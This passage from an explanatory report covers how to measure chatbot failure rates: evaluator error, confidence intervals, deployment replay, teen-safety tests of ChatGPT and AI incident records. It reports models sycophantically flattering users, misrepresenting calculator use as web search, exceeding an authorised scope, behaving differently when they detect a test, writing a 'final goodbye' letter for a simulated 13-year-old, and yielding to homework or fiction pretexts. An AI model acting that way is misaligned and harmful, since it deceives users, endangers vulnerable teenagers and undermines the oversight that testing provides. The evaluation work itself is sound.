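| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The success rate on the same 520 Llama-3 answers ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the classifier. The HarmBench classifier flagged ten answers, all of which the human had also labelled harmful, but it missed 16 others that the human had labelled harmful, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's classifier flagged 40, and the human agreed with only six. Nearly all the rest were refusals, mostly of requests for bombs or weapons. This classifier reads the answer without the request, so it can flag a refusal just because it mentions bombs.

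The eight evaluators all agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but most of those answers were obviously fine. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 harmful answers. The human labels are also an imperfect standard because they come from one person.

Some of the disagreement arises because evaluators measure different things. They may measure compliance, meaning whether the model did what the user asked, or harmful consequence, meaning whether the answer could hurt someone. The joke headline about the pizza-powered Tesla complied with the request but was unlikely to hurt anyone. Wan and colleagues combined the two measures in their hand labels. For weapons or hacking requests, an answer only had to give steps towards the goal, even if they wouldn't work, while fake news had to be capable of causing harm.

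Checking whether a chatbot complied with a request is nearly useless for scoring ordinary failures. Parents who ask whether their baby's fever can wait until Monday have made a harmless request, and a scorer that searches for refusal phrases would count every helpful reply as a successful attack. A refusal can itself be the failure if the chatbot won't discuss medicine and the parents conclude that nothing is urgent. The clinics' evaluator needs a definition of failure based on consequences, such as "a reasonable parent who followed this answer would delay urgent care". Wan and colleagues also noticed that an annotator who can tell whether code works may still accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country, which is another reason to have medical staff judge the answers.

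Many evaluators give a score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose the cutoff for success. When GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, a cutoff of 3 gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only the maximum score gave 1.3% for the same models and answers. With a version that scored from 0 to 10, the success rate varied only between 5.6% and 6.2% as the cutoff changed, because most of the scores were at the two ends of the scale.

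Small scoring differences are common. In *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023), people and GPT-4 rated 266 answers from 1 to 5 on how well they stuck to the source documents. Their scores matched 60% of the time and were within one point 80.5% of the time. A one-point difference is harmless in the middle of the safe range, but at the cutoff it changes whether an answer counts as a failure. The clinics should choose their cutoff before they see any scores, for the same reason they should set their acceptable level of risk in advance.

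### From 12 flagged answers to a daily number

In a hypothetical example, an AI company wants to know how often its public chatbot gives dangerous advice to parents of sick babies. Its testers ask 300 questions, and an evaluator flags 12 of the answers (4%) as dangerous.

Another 300 questions of the same kind would probably produce a slightly different count. The Wilson interval gives a range of underlying rates that fit the result. If r is the flagged rate, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, then:

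interval = [r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 12 out of 300, this gives about 2.3% to 6.9%. The more familiar formula, r ± z√(r(1 − r)/n), is simpler, but NIST's *Confidence intervals*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, calls it inferior because its lower limit can fall below zero. It also doesn't work when a test finds no failures, because it gives a range of 0% to 0%.

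The Wilson interval covers only the luck of the draw, and the evaluator makes mistakes too. Suppose it catches 80% of harmful answers (its catch rate, c) and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate, f). If t is the true rate of harmful answers, the flagged rate should be:

r = c × t + f × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (r − f) ÷ (c − f) = (0.04 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02) ≈ 2.6%

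This is an old formula from epidemiology, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it whenever a language model does the judging. About 8 of the 300 answers are harmful, and the evaluator catches 6 of them. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 292 harmless answers, which is another 6, so half of its flags are false alarms. Raw rates tend to be too high when failures are rare and too low when they are common. For this evaluator, the change from too high to too low comes at a true rate of about 9%.

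Now suppose people have 10 million conversations with the chatbot each day, and one in 1,000 of them resembles the test:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 0.0256 ≈ 256 failures a day

This looks far more precise than it is. The company has to estimate the evaluator's error rates from a sample of answers that people have labelled, and those estimates are uncertain as well. Lee and colleagues combine the sources of error in one formula:

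standard error of t = √[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² × c(1 − c)/m₁] ÷ (c − f)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers in the labelled sample. With 200 harmless and 50 harmful answers, and after small adjustments for sample size, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0% to about 6.9%. So the chatbot could be causing anywhere from almost no failures to nearly 700 a day. With ten times as many answers in both the test and the labelled sample, the interval would narrow to about 1.4% to 3.8%.

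The false-alarm rate affects the corrected rate much more here than the catch rate does. If the evaluator wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers instead of 2%, the corrected rate falls by half, to 1.3%. If it catches 70% of harmful answers instead of 80%, the corrected rate rises only to 2.9%. Most of the labelling effort should therefore go to harmless answers. Lee and colleagues' rule of thumb gives seven or eight of them for every harmful one in this case.

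With only 300 answers, though, the company should have qualified people read them all. Lee and colleagues compared using a fixed number of human labels to check an automated evaluator with using them to estimate the rate directly. On a benchmark of human preferences, direct human labelling was more precise than using any of the seven language models they tried as evaluators. Automated evaluators did better on an easier benchmark, and they make more sense when a company has tens of thousands of answers to score.

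The weakest assumption in the example is that one in 1,000 conversations resembles the test. If the figure is one in 10,000, the estimate falls to 26 failures a day, and if it is one in 100, the estimate rises to about 2,560. The estimate also assumes that real parents' questions are as likely to cause a failure as the testers' were. The company can improve both assumptions by reading a sample of its own logs. Outside evaluators generally can't, because users' conversations are private, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog.

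### What a clean retest rules out

The company repairs the chatbot and asks it 300 new questions of the same kind. This time people read every answer and find no failures. If the true failure rate were still 2.6%, this would happen by luck in only about one in 2,400 retests, so the repair very probably helped.

It doesn't follow that the failure rate is now zero. If the true rate is t, the chance of n clean tries in a row is (1 − t)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving gives a true rate of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three:

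upper 95% limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean tries

After 300 clean tries, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chatbot in the invented example would fail 100 times a day. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean tries. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, offered this rule as a reminder to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without complications.

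The tries also have to be independent. If testers ask 30 questions ten times each, they may learn little more from the 300 answers than from 30, for which the upper limit is about 10%. Someone planning 30,000 tries would need a huge variety of situations, which is much harder than repeating the same questions.

Finding no failures is also weaker evidence if the search could easily have missed them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before trusting a finding of no harm. If the company had relied on its automated evaluator, which misses a fifth of harmful answers, the upper limit would rise from 1% to 1.25%. It would then be a warning sign if the evaluator flagged nothing, because an evaluator with a 2% false-alarm rate should flag about six of 300 harmless answers and has only about a 1 in 400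 chance of flagging none. The likelier explanation is that the answers have changed in a way that affects the evaluator, for example because the chatbot now refuses every medical question.

AI companies have published failure rates of zero. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. That is a big improvement, but how much it shows about the rarity of the behaviour depends on the number and variety of cases tested. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, on 3 September. On 9 September, the company added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

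Testers can estimate how often a rare failure occurs without running 30,000 tries. A question that gets a safe answer today may still have, say, a 1 in 500 chance of getting a harmful one, and testers can estimate that chance even if they never see the harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how the highest of these chances grows as the test set gets larger, then extends the trend to even larger sets. Forecasts for 90,000 questions, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases.

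The method works less well when real users do something the test set doesn't include. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tested such forecasts on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven models. The clinics would face this problem if none of their testers thought to ask about a baby who had swallowed a battery.

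### Why a success rate is not the rate in use

A 20% success rate in red teaming doesn't mean that users get a harmful answer one time in five, because red teamers choose their questions to cause failures, and even the wording of their instructions affects the rate. In the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", because it built the tests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly.

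A hard test may not even show whether a failure is becoming more or less common. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked at 13 cases at OpenAI in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's hard prompts predicted the right direction in seven of them, about what chance would give.

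OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) forecasts how often a new model will fail by replaying real conversations. The researchers take recent conversations, delete the old model's last reply, have the new model write another, and count the failures. After release, they compare the forecast with how often the new model fails in its actual conversations. The method got 12 of the 13 predictions right. Using about 1.3 million conversations, the researchers found that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

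Replay also makes a test harder to recognise. This matters because a model that detects a test may behave better than usual. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly 100% of conversations in some traditional tests.

The method's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a web search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast was too low mainly because the replay didn't reproduce the chatbot's normal working environment well enough. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay was more useful for the failures whose rates changed a lot, which a company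 most needs to know about.

A language model scored the answers both before and after release. If it consistently misses some kind of harm, the forecast and the rate measured after release will agree, but both will be wrong. People would have to label a sample of the answers to detect this.

Replay can't replace red teaming for very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million. But the invented chatbot would produce that failure about once a day. A red team could search for it without estimating its rate, and a single transcript would prove that it can happen. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof".

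Outsiders can run a less accurate version using public conversations. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat dataset instead of its own recent ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The clinics have no chatbot logs yet, but they could, with permission, try questions that patients have sent through their website, after removing names.

### When two models' rates can be compared

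A fair comparison needs the same questions, the same number of tries per question, and an evaluator that is equally accurate on both models. Published comparisons often fail on the second of these. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported a success rate of 89% for one attack and 31% for another on the same Llama 2 model. For the first attack, the researchers generated 392 answers to each request and judged the most promising one. For the second, they generated a single answer. If each answer has just a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 392 tries is:

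1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

Repeating a weak attack can make it look strong. Chouldechova and colleagues sent a Llama 2 model harmful requests with no tricks added, 50 times each, on a setting that made its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as harmful. An earlier study, which used a different evaluator, reported 88% for the best of 17 sophisticated attacks on the same model.

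The right number of tries to measure depends on the user. Someone seeking instructions for a weapon can ask many times and needs only one good answer, so it makes sense to measure the best of many tries. A worried parent will probably ask once and act on the reply. For most ordinary failures, the single-try rate is the right one to compare.

An evaluator may make different mistakes on two models, so using the same one for both doesn't ensure a fair comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful answers 50% of the time, and the evaluator judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. But the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the evaluator tends to miss harmful answers from the first model and to flag harmless answers from the second.

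Similarly, in the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier made Llama-2 look more vulnerable than Llama-3, OpenAI's classifier made it look less vulnerable, and the human labels showed no clear difference. Large gaps in measured success rates are safer to trust. Wan and colleagues also tried an attack that disables refusals inside the model, and all eight evaluators rated it between 58 and 91 percentage points more successful than GCG.

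Correcting for the evaluator's errors can make a comparison worse if the company measures those errors on one model and assumes they apply to the other. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) recommends checking the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate for each model separately. This difference is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. It was 0.78 in the invented example. When Fiedler had language models mark two other models' answers to biology exam questions, one evaluator scored 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. In that subject, a shared correction could make the less accurate model appear more accurate with high confidence.

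The same problem can arise with two versions of one chatbot, because an update may change the style of its answers as well as their safety. A company that wants to measure how much an update helped should have people label a sample of answers from each version.

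## What tests and incident records show about ordinary failures

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, a set of instructions, filters and settings that ChatGPT turns on for accounts that seem to belong to people aged 13 to 17. By mid-October two advocacy groups had tested it, and one of them had run the same prompts before and after the launch. Their results are unusually useful because they come from the product teenagers use rather than from the model alone. The groups seem to disagree about how dangerous its answers are.

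### Two tests of ChatGPT's answers to teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Harm (CCDH), known until this year as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, ran its test from 13 to 16 October. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that researchers set up four free ChatGPT accounts, one each for the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada. Each belonged to a simulated 13-year-old and was linked to a parent's account. The researchers asked ChatGPT the same 30 questions from each account, ten each on eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm, and started a new conversation for every question.

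The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, or 41%. Of the 40 answers about eating disorders, 20 were harmful. The researchers then spent up to 20 minutes retrying each of the 71 answers they had judged safe, often by saying that the question was for homework, research or fiction. Another 49 conversations produced a harmful answer, bringing the total to 98 of 120, or 82%. That may be slightly low, because OpenAI paused the Irish account partway through and the researchers counted its unfinished attempts as safe.

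The 41% figure is for a child who asks once, and the 82% figure is for a child who keeps pushing. Both are based on only 30 different questions, and neither measures the rate in ordinary use.

OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that CCDH's method isn't applied consistently across AI products. That objection would matter for a ranking of chatbots, but it is a weak response to the transcripts. *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that one answer was a "final goodbye" letter for a simulated 13-year-old. Most people would call that a failure without needing a precise definition of harm. The definition matters more for less extreme answers, and CCDH is not a neutral judge. It says its earlier research is helping Oregon, which sued OpenAI in November.

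*ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports the larger test, run by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of the non-profit Common Sense Media. Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. They found that ChatGPT generally did not give teenagers methods of self-harm, plans for restricting food, or romantic or sexual roleplay. Specialists who read its answers about crises thought much of the content was clinically sound. In one sequence about an eating disorder, the chatbot refused to name a minimum number of calories, recognised signs of physical danger, and repeatedly advised the girl to tell her mother and see a doctor.

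This is hard to reconcile with CCDH's 41%, but the two groups asked different questions and looked for different things. CCDH counted an answer as harmful if it contained something that could help a child hurt themselves, even if it also gave a crisis helpline. The institute mainly looked at whether the chatbot directed a teenager in trouble to someone who could help. A reply with a helpline number and a dangerous tip would therefore fail CCDH's test but could pass much of the institute's. The institute would mark down a kind, accurate reply that never suggested talking to anyone, though CCDH would not count it as harmful.

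### Did the chatbot send teenagers to someone who could help?

The institute's strongest evidence comes from 390 prompts about mental health. Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that replies to 201 of them should include a crisis resource. Testers ran these prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds, before and after the launch, and checked what each reply contained.

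| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, 74% of the replies offered at least one of the three resources, down from 77%. That drop is about six replies and could easily be chance. The changes within single topics are much larger. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 64% to 32% for psychosis, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. For suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%, though 88% of those replies offered some resource in both rounds.

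Chatbots can refer people to crisis resources too often. The psychiatrists thought none of the 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one for 27 of them. A teenager who sees a helpline under every question about concentrating in class may have stopped reading them by the time they need one.

OpenAI disputes the study's findings. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), the company said its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the study period. Both findings could be true. The chatbot may show teenagers more hotlines because more of them ask about a crisis, or because it adds hotlines where nobody needs them, while still responding to a smaller share of serious disclosures with a hotline. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how often the chatbot gave a referral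 in under-18 conversations where a clinician would want one.

The institute admits two weaknesses. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the teen settings may not have caused the changes it found. The institute also didn't measure how often its scorers agreed with each other, although few judgements in this field are easier than whether a reply names a hotline. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) discloses that Common Sense Media takes funding from OpenAI. This is a smaller worry, because the funding would be a reason to go easy on the company, and the institute gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk".

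### Why parents heard so little

Parents can link their OpenAI account to their child's and get a warning, without a transcript, if the child seems to be in danger. Brinsa explains that the system looks for signs that a teenager might hurt themselves, and a small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to contact the parent.

Accounts of the CCDH test differ on how well ChatGPT's parental alerts worked. Newsroom America repeats CCDH's statement that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases, while Brinsa counts three alerts, which reached two of the four parents. Both describe the same result. Three alerts is very few for 98 harmful conversations, but half of the parents learned that something was wrong.

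To test the alerts, the institute created more than a dozen new accounts, on which testers played teenagers in crisis for five minutes to an hour. It also watched for alerts during its main rounds of mental-health prompts.

| Test | Accounts | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Institute, new accounts | More than a dozen, in the US | None |
| Institute, before launch | One, over several weeks | Two, arriving three hours and three days after the first crisis disclosure |
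| Institute, after launch | One, over several weeks | Two, each within an hour of testing on that topic |
| CCDH | Four, linked at least a day before testing | Two to the Irish parent, one to the UK parent, none to the American or Canadian parents |

OpenAI says parent and teen accounts take several hours to finish linking, so much of the Youth AI Safety Institute's testing was over before alerts could work. That is a fair objection to some of the testing. When the institute checked, some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and no parent in either group had received an alert. CCDH waited at least a day after linking accounts, then watched the American and Canadian parents' inboxes for five days after testing ended. The linking delay can't explain why those parents received no alerts, or why the chatbot's replies left out referrals.

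The institute theorizes that alerts depend on a long history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious any one of them is. CCDH's results make this doubtful. Its UK and Irish parents got warnings within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, on accounts that researchers had only recently set up. One of the institute's alerts came on 28 August, three days after its second round of testing began, so that account also had a short history unless testers had already been using it.

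Inconsistent detection or inconsistent human review seems at least as likely as either theory, but outsiders can't see which conversations reached a reviewer. It would help to know how many conversations the system flags, how many of those lead to an alert, and how long the alerts take. Some companies have faster systems, at least on a smaller scale. In the institute's tests of mental-health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

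Sometimes, though, it is better not to alert a parent. One of the institute's invented teenagers, 14-year-old Amara, lives with an abusive father, and telling him what she said could put her in more danger. Teenagers may also stop asking for help if they expect every awkward question to reach their parents. Neither group measured how often the system sends alerts it shouldn't, so OpenAI could make both sets of results look better by alerting parents about everything.

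### When the company and the testers disagree about the promise

Parents can also set Study Hours, during which new chats start in a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers. A teenager can leave this mode by deleting the tag "@study" from a message. When testers did so, ChatGPT completed every homework assignment they gave it. The institute calls this a failure. OpenAI told Fried that it intentionally chose a flexible design after talking to teenagers and education experts. OpenAI's help page accurately describes Study Hours as a setting for how new chats begin. Whether the feature fails depends on what parents expect it to do, and many probably expect it to keep teenagers from leaving the tutoring mode.

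The dispute over age is more serious, because the teen protections don't apply in full until ChatGPT classifies a user as under 18. Testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds, then spent seven days writing about puberty, school lockers and lifts from their parents. They sent about 1,000 prompts and sometimes said outright that they were 13. The chatbot repeated that age, but the accounts never moved to the teen version.

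OpenAI says it deliberately looks for several signals, can take up to two weeks to decide, and gives such users some extra protection in the meantime. The testers stopped after one week, so they have shown that a 13-year-old who lies at sign-up can spend a week without the full protections, but not that the switch never happens. In January, Common Sense Media (2026) also criticised xAI's chatbot Grok for poorly identifying users under 18.

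Younger teenagers probably need the protections most. Earlier research by Common Sense Media found that 13- and 14-year-olds were significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice, PBS reported.

### Six ways AI systems cause harm

Tests like these are based on someone's idea of what might go wrong, while incident records are databases or official accounts of harms that AI systems have caused in real use. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that started in November 2020, had recorded more than 1,200 harmful events and near misses by October 2025.

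*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) uses a database of AI incidents to work out how harm comes about. Hoffmann works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). She and her colleagues had studied more than 200 incidents in detail, tracing how each led from the use of the system to the harm. She identified six mechanisms from these incidents, then checked them against a random sample of 200, because the first set wasn't random and the database had since grown by more than half.

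| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that turn photos of women into fake nudes |
| Misuse | A user turns a system to harmful ends against the developer's wishes | Hackers using ChatGPT to write phishing messages |
| Attack | Someone interferes with the system itself | Prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules |
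| AI failure | The system makes errors, breaks down or is biased | Facial recognition that leads police to arrest the wrong person |
| Failure of human oversight | People who should catch the system's mistakes don't | Drivers who stop watching the road in a partly self-driving car |
| Integration harm | The system works as intended but does damage where it is used | Scheduling software that makes workers' hours unpredictable |

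An incident can involve several mechanisms. AI failure was the most common and played a part in 89 of the 200 incidents. In another 48, Hoffmann couldn't tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built a harmful one, because outsiders often can't see which model a scammer or abuser is using.

Testing a model in isolation can find many AI failures, and red teaming can reveal some routes to misuse and attack. It helps much less with harm by design, such as an app for making fake nudes, because the app works as its maker intends. Hoffmann warns that looking only at the model is especially likely to neglect the last two mechanisms in the table.

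Her best example of failed oversight is an English test that immigrants to the UK had to pass. The testing company, ETS, used voice recognition to find people who had sat the test for someone else. Two staff members had to agree before the company declared a result invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Staff should have concluded that the software was faulty, but they declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations. A good test of the software might have caught the excess flags, but it could not have shown how little the two human checks would do to correct them.

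Sometimes the people in charge can see the problem but have reasons not to act on it. NarxCare, a tool used in American healthcare, scores each patient's risk of opioid misuse. Its maker says the score should inform doctors' decisions rather than replace them. But many states require doctors to consult the system before prescribing, and in some, law enforcement can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licence follow the score, and some patients in severe pain have struggled to get medicine they need.

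Integration harm is even harder to find by testing, because it can occur when the system is accurate. Chicago's police adopted ShotSpotter, which detects gunfire with microphones, in 2016. Over the next six years, officers were sent out on its alerts about 70 times a day, roughly doubling the earlier number of dispatches. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911 and were less likely to make an arrest when they arrived. Testing how well the system recognises gunshots would not have revealed these effects.

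The clinics planning a health chatbot could cause the same kind of harm. If the chatbot answers most questions well, the clinics might put fewer nurses on their telephone line. Patients who can't use the chatbot would then wait longer for a nurse, and some would get worse while they wait. A red team could read every transcript and miss this harm, because the chatbot's answers could all be good.

### Bias and medical errors in the records

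One of the best-known entries concerns COMPAS, a program American courts used to predict whether defendants would commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied the scores of more than 18,000 people. Among those who did not reoffend, the program had labelled black defendants high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. After an appeal court reduced a sentence, one judge admitted that the score had influenced him.

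The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score was about equally accurate for both groups. That can be true at the same time as ProPublica's finding, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 250 of 1,000 in another. In both groups the program catches 60% of those who reoffend, and 60% of the people it labels high risk do reoffend:

- In the first group it labels 500 people high risk and is wrong about 200 of them. These are 40% of the 500 who never reoffend.
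- In the second group it labels 250 people high risk and is wrong about 100 of them. These are 13% of the 750 who never reoffend.

A program that predicts reoffending will wrongly label some people high-risk. Its maker can divide these errors by the number of people labeled high-risk and find no bias, while a critic can divide the same errors by the number of people who did not reoffend and find a rate three times as high for one group. When reoffending rates differ between groups, no imperfect program can make both measures equal while catching the same share of reoffenders in each group. So a claim that a system is or isn't biased should state which errors it counts and out of whom. When deciding whether to jail someone, the critic's measure seems more important, though fairness researchers still argue about this.

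The clearest medical error in Hoffmann's account involved a much simpler algorithm, which Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Many people's hours fell sharply although their health hadn't changed. The algorithm mishandled conditions including diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme. People complained, but neither the state agency nor the software vendor found the mistake until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the algorithm.

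Hoffmann concludes from cases like this that the risk of harm has so far depended only weakly on how capable a model is. The records show that simple systems can do a great deal of damage, and that rules aimed only at the most powerful models would miss it. They are weaker evidence about how risk depends on capability in general, because simple systems have been in use for longer and in more places. They would account for many of the recorded incidents even if each system were less dangerous than a frontier model.

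### What an incident database can count

An incident database can prove that a kind of harm happens, which a red team working with invented patients cannot. It can also show that the harm recurs. At least eleven entries describe wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition, too many to attribute entirely to one careless police department.

The AI Incident Database can't show how often a harm happens, because it doesn't record the times a system worked properly. Its count of harms is also hard to interpret, because one entry may describe one event or thousands. For example, the entry for ProPublica's investigation covers decisions about thousands of defendants, while the entry for a wrongful arrest covers one person.

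The database also depends largely on journalists. Hoffmann expects it to contain too many attention-grabbing incidents and too few dull ones, such as a bad shift schedule. A chatbot like the hypothetical one in the previous section, which gave dangerous advice to about 256 worried parents a day, might never appear in it. Most of the parents would never learn that the advice was wrong, and those who did would have to tell a reporter or a lawyer for the failure to be recorded.

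This makes trends hard to interpret. The database gained 279 incidents between January and October 2025. AI systems may have become more harmful, more people may have been using them, or editors may have become more interested in the subject. All three probably contributed, but we can't tell from the count alone how much each did.

Slow harms, such as growing reliance on a companion chatbot, rarely enter the database because they don't happen on any single day. Hoffmann gives another example, students who rely on AI so heavily that they don't learn. To measure such harms, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and compare them with similar people who used AI less.

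Hoffmann wants governments to require companies to report incidents, with details of the system involved. Researchers would then know which model was involved and rely less on newspapers. It would help even more if companies also reported how much people used each system, so that researchers could calculate the rate of incidents. But companies can only report harm they know about, and in Arkansas it took a court case to uncover it.

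### Does finding a failure lead to a lasting fix?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, including when they described bad ideas or distorted beliefs. The company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI, the update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the test and trial results were good.

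The trial with users was a particularly poor safeguard against flattery. People tend to like being flattered, so a flattering model can score well in a trial that measures whether they like its answers. The expert testers' vague unease was better evidence than the scores. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

Withdrawing a bad version ends that version's problems, but the next model can have its own. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, and OpenAI claimed that it was safer. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that CCDH sent each model 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. CCDH found that GPT-5 was more likely to give harmful answers and to keep risky conversations going.

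The institute's 2026 comparison shows that an update can make a chatbot's answers better in some ways and worse in others. After the launch, ChatGPT named hotlines far more often to teenagers who mentioned drugs, and it suggested a trusted adult more often overall. Its answers got worse in other ways, perhaps because they were about half as long. Nearly every reply to a serious disclosure had contained a question before the launch, usually a safety check such as whether the teenager felt faint or had chest pain, but only 13% did afterwards. On the same prompts, the reading level also rose from about eighth grade to tenth grade because the answers contained more clinical vocabulary.

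OpenAI's new rules for users under 18 say that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings, but this promise seems to have changed almost nothing. When testers said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, both before and after the launch, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It reliably suggested a trusted adult when testers described a risky relationship with another person, but rarely did so when the relationship was with ChatGPT itself.

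The homework tests showed a similar pattern. OpenAI added a reminder to ChatGPT that suggests the tutoring mode when a teenager tries to get it to do an assignment. The reminder appeared in 91% of the institute's runs, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments, up from about 80% before the change. A company that measured success by how often the reminder appeared would wrongly conclude that the fix had worked.

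Companies seem to repair the failures that get the most attention. In November 2025, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) found that leading chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, after a year of lawsuits and news stories about such conversations. But in announcing the results, Common Sense Media (2025) said that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI still consistently missed signs of other conditions. The 2026 figures are similarly uneven, with chatbots doing much worse on hotlines for depression and psychosis than for suicide.

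CCDH's results for 2025 and 2026 aren't comparable, so the fall in its share of harmful answers from 53% to 41% doesn't establish progress. CommBox's *Fake friend* explains that the 2025 figure, 638 harmful answers out of 1,200, came from the API, the connection that software developers use, whereas the 2026 test used ordinary accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Any protections that depend on a user's age would have applied only to the 2026 test. In both years, researchers could get past refusals by giving a pretext. In 2025, they told ChatGPT that a question was "for a friend" or "for a presentation", and fourteen months later, pretexts about homework and fiction still worked.

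Common Sense Media's ratings don't measure change well either. Its rating of ChatGPT worsened from moderate risk in mid-2025 to high risk that October and unacceptable risk a year later. But the Youth AI Safety Institute warns that its tests expanded in the meantime and that the latest rating merges two earlier assessments, one of which was already "Unacceptable".

Fixes also depend on someone at the company reading the complaint. For *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, CCDH created an account for a simulated 13-year-old in Dublin and submitted 20 reports of harmful content from ChatGPT through OpenAI's European reporting form. CCDH says OpenAI did not respond to 19 of them. The company may have acted on some of those without replying, but a child or parent who filed one would have no way to know.

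A convincing test of whether a fix lasts would require asking every major version of a product the same questions over several years, as well as a second set of questions the company had never seen. A regulator could fund this more reliably than a campaign group. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) is a possible starting point for Canada. It tested four widely used chatbots, as the public uses them, against the categories of harm in a proposed Canadian law.

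## What tests and incidents show about catastrophic scenarios

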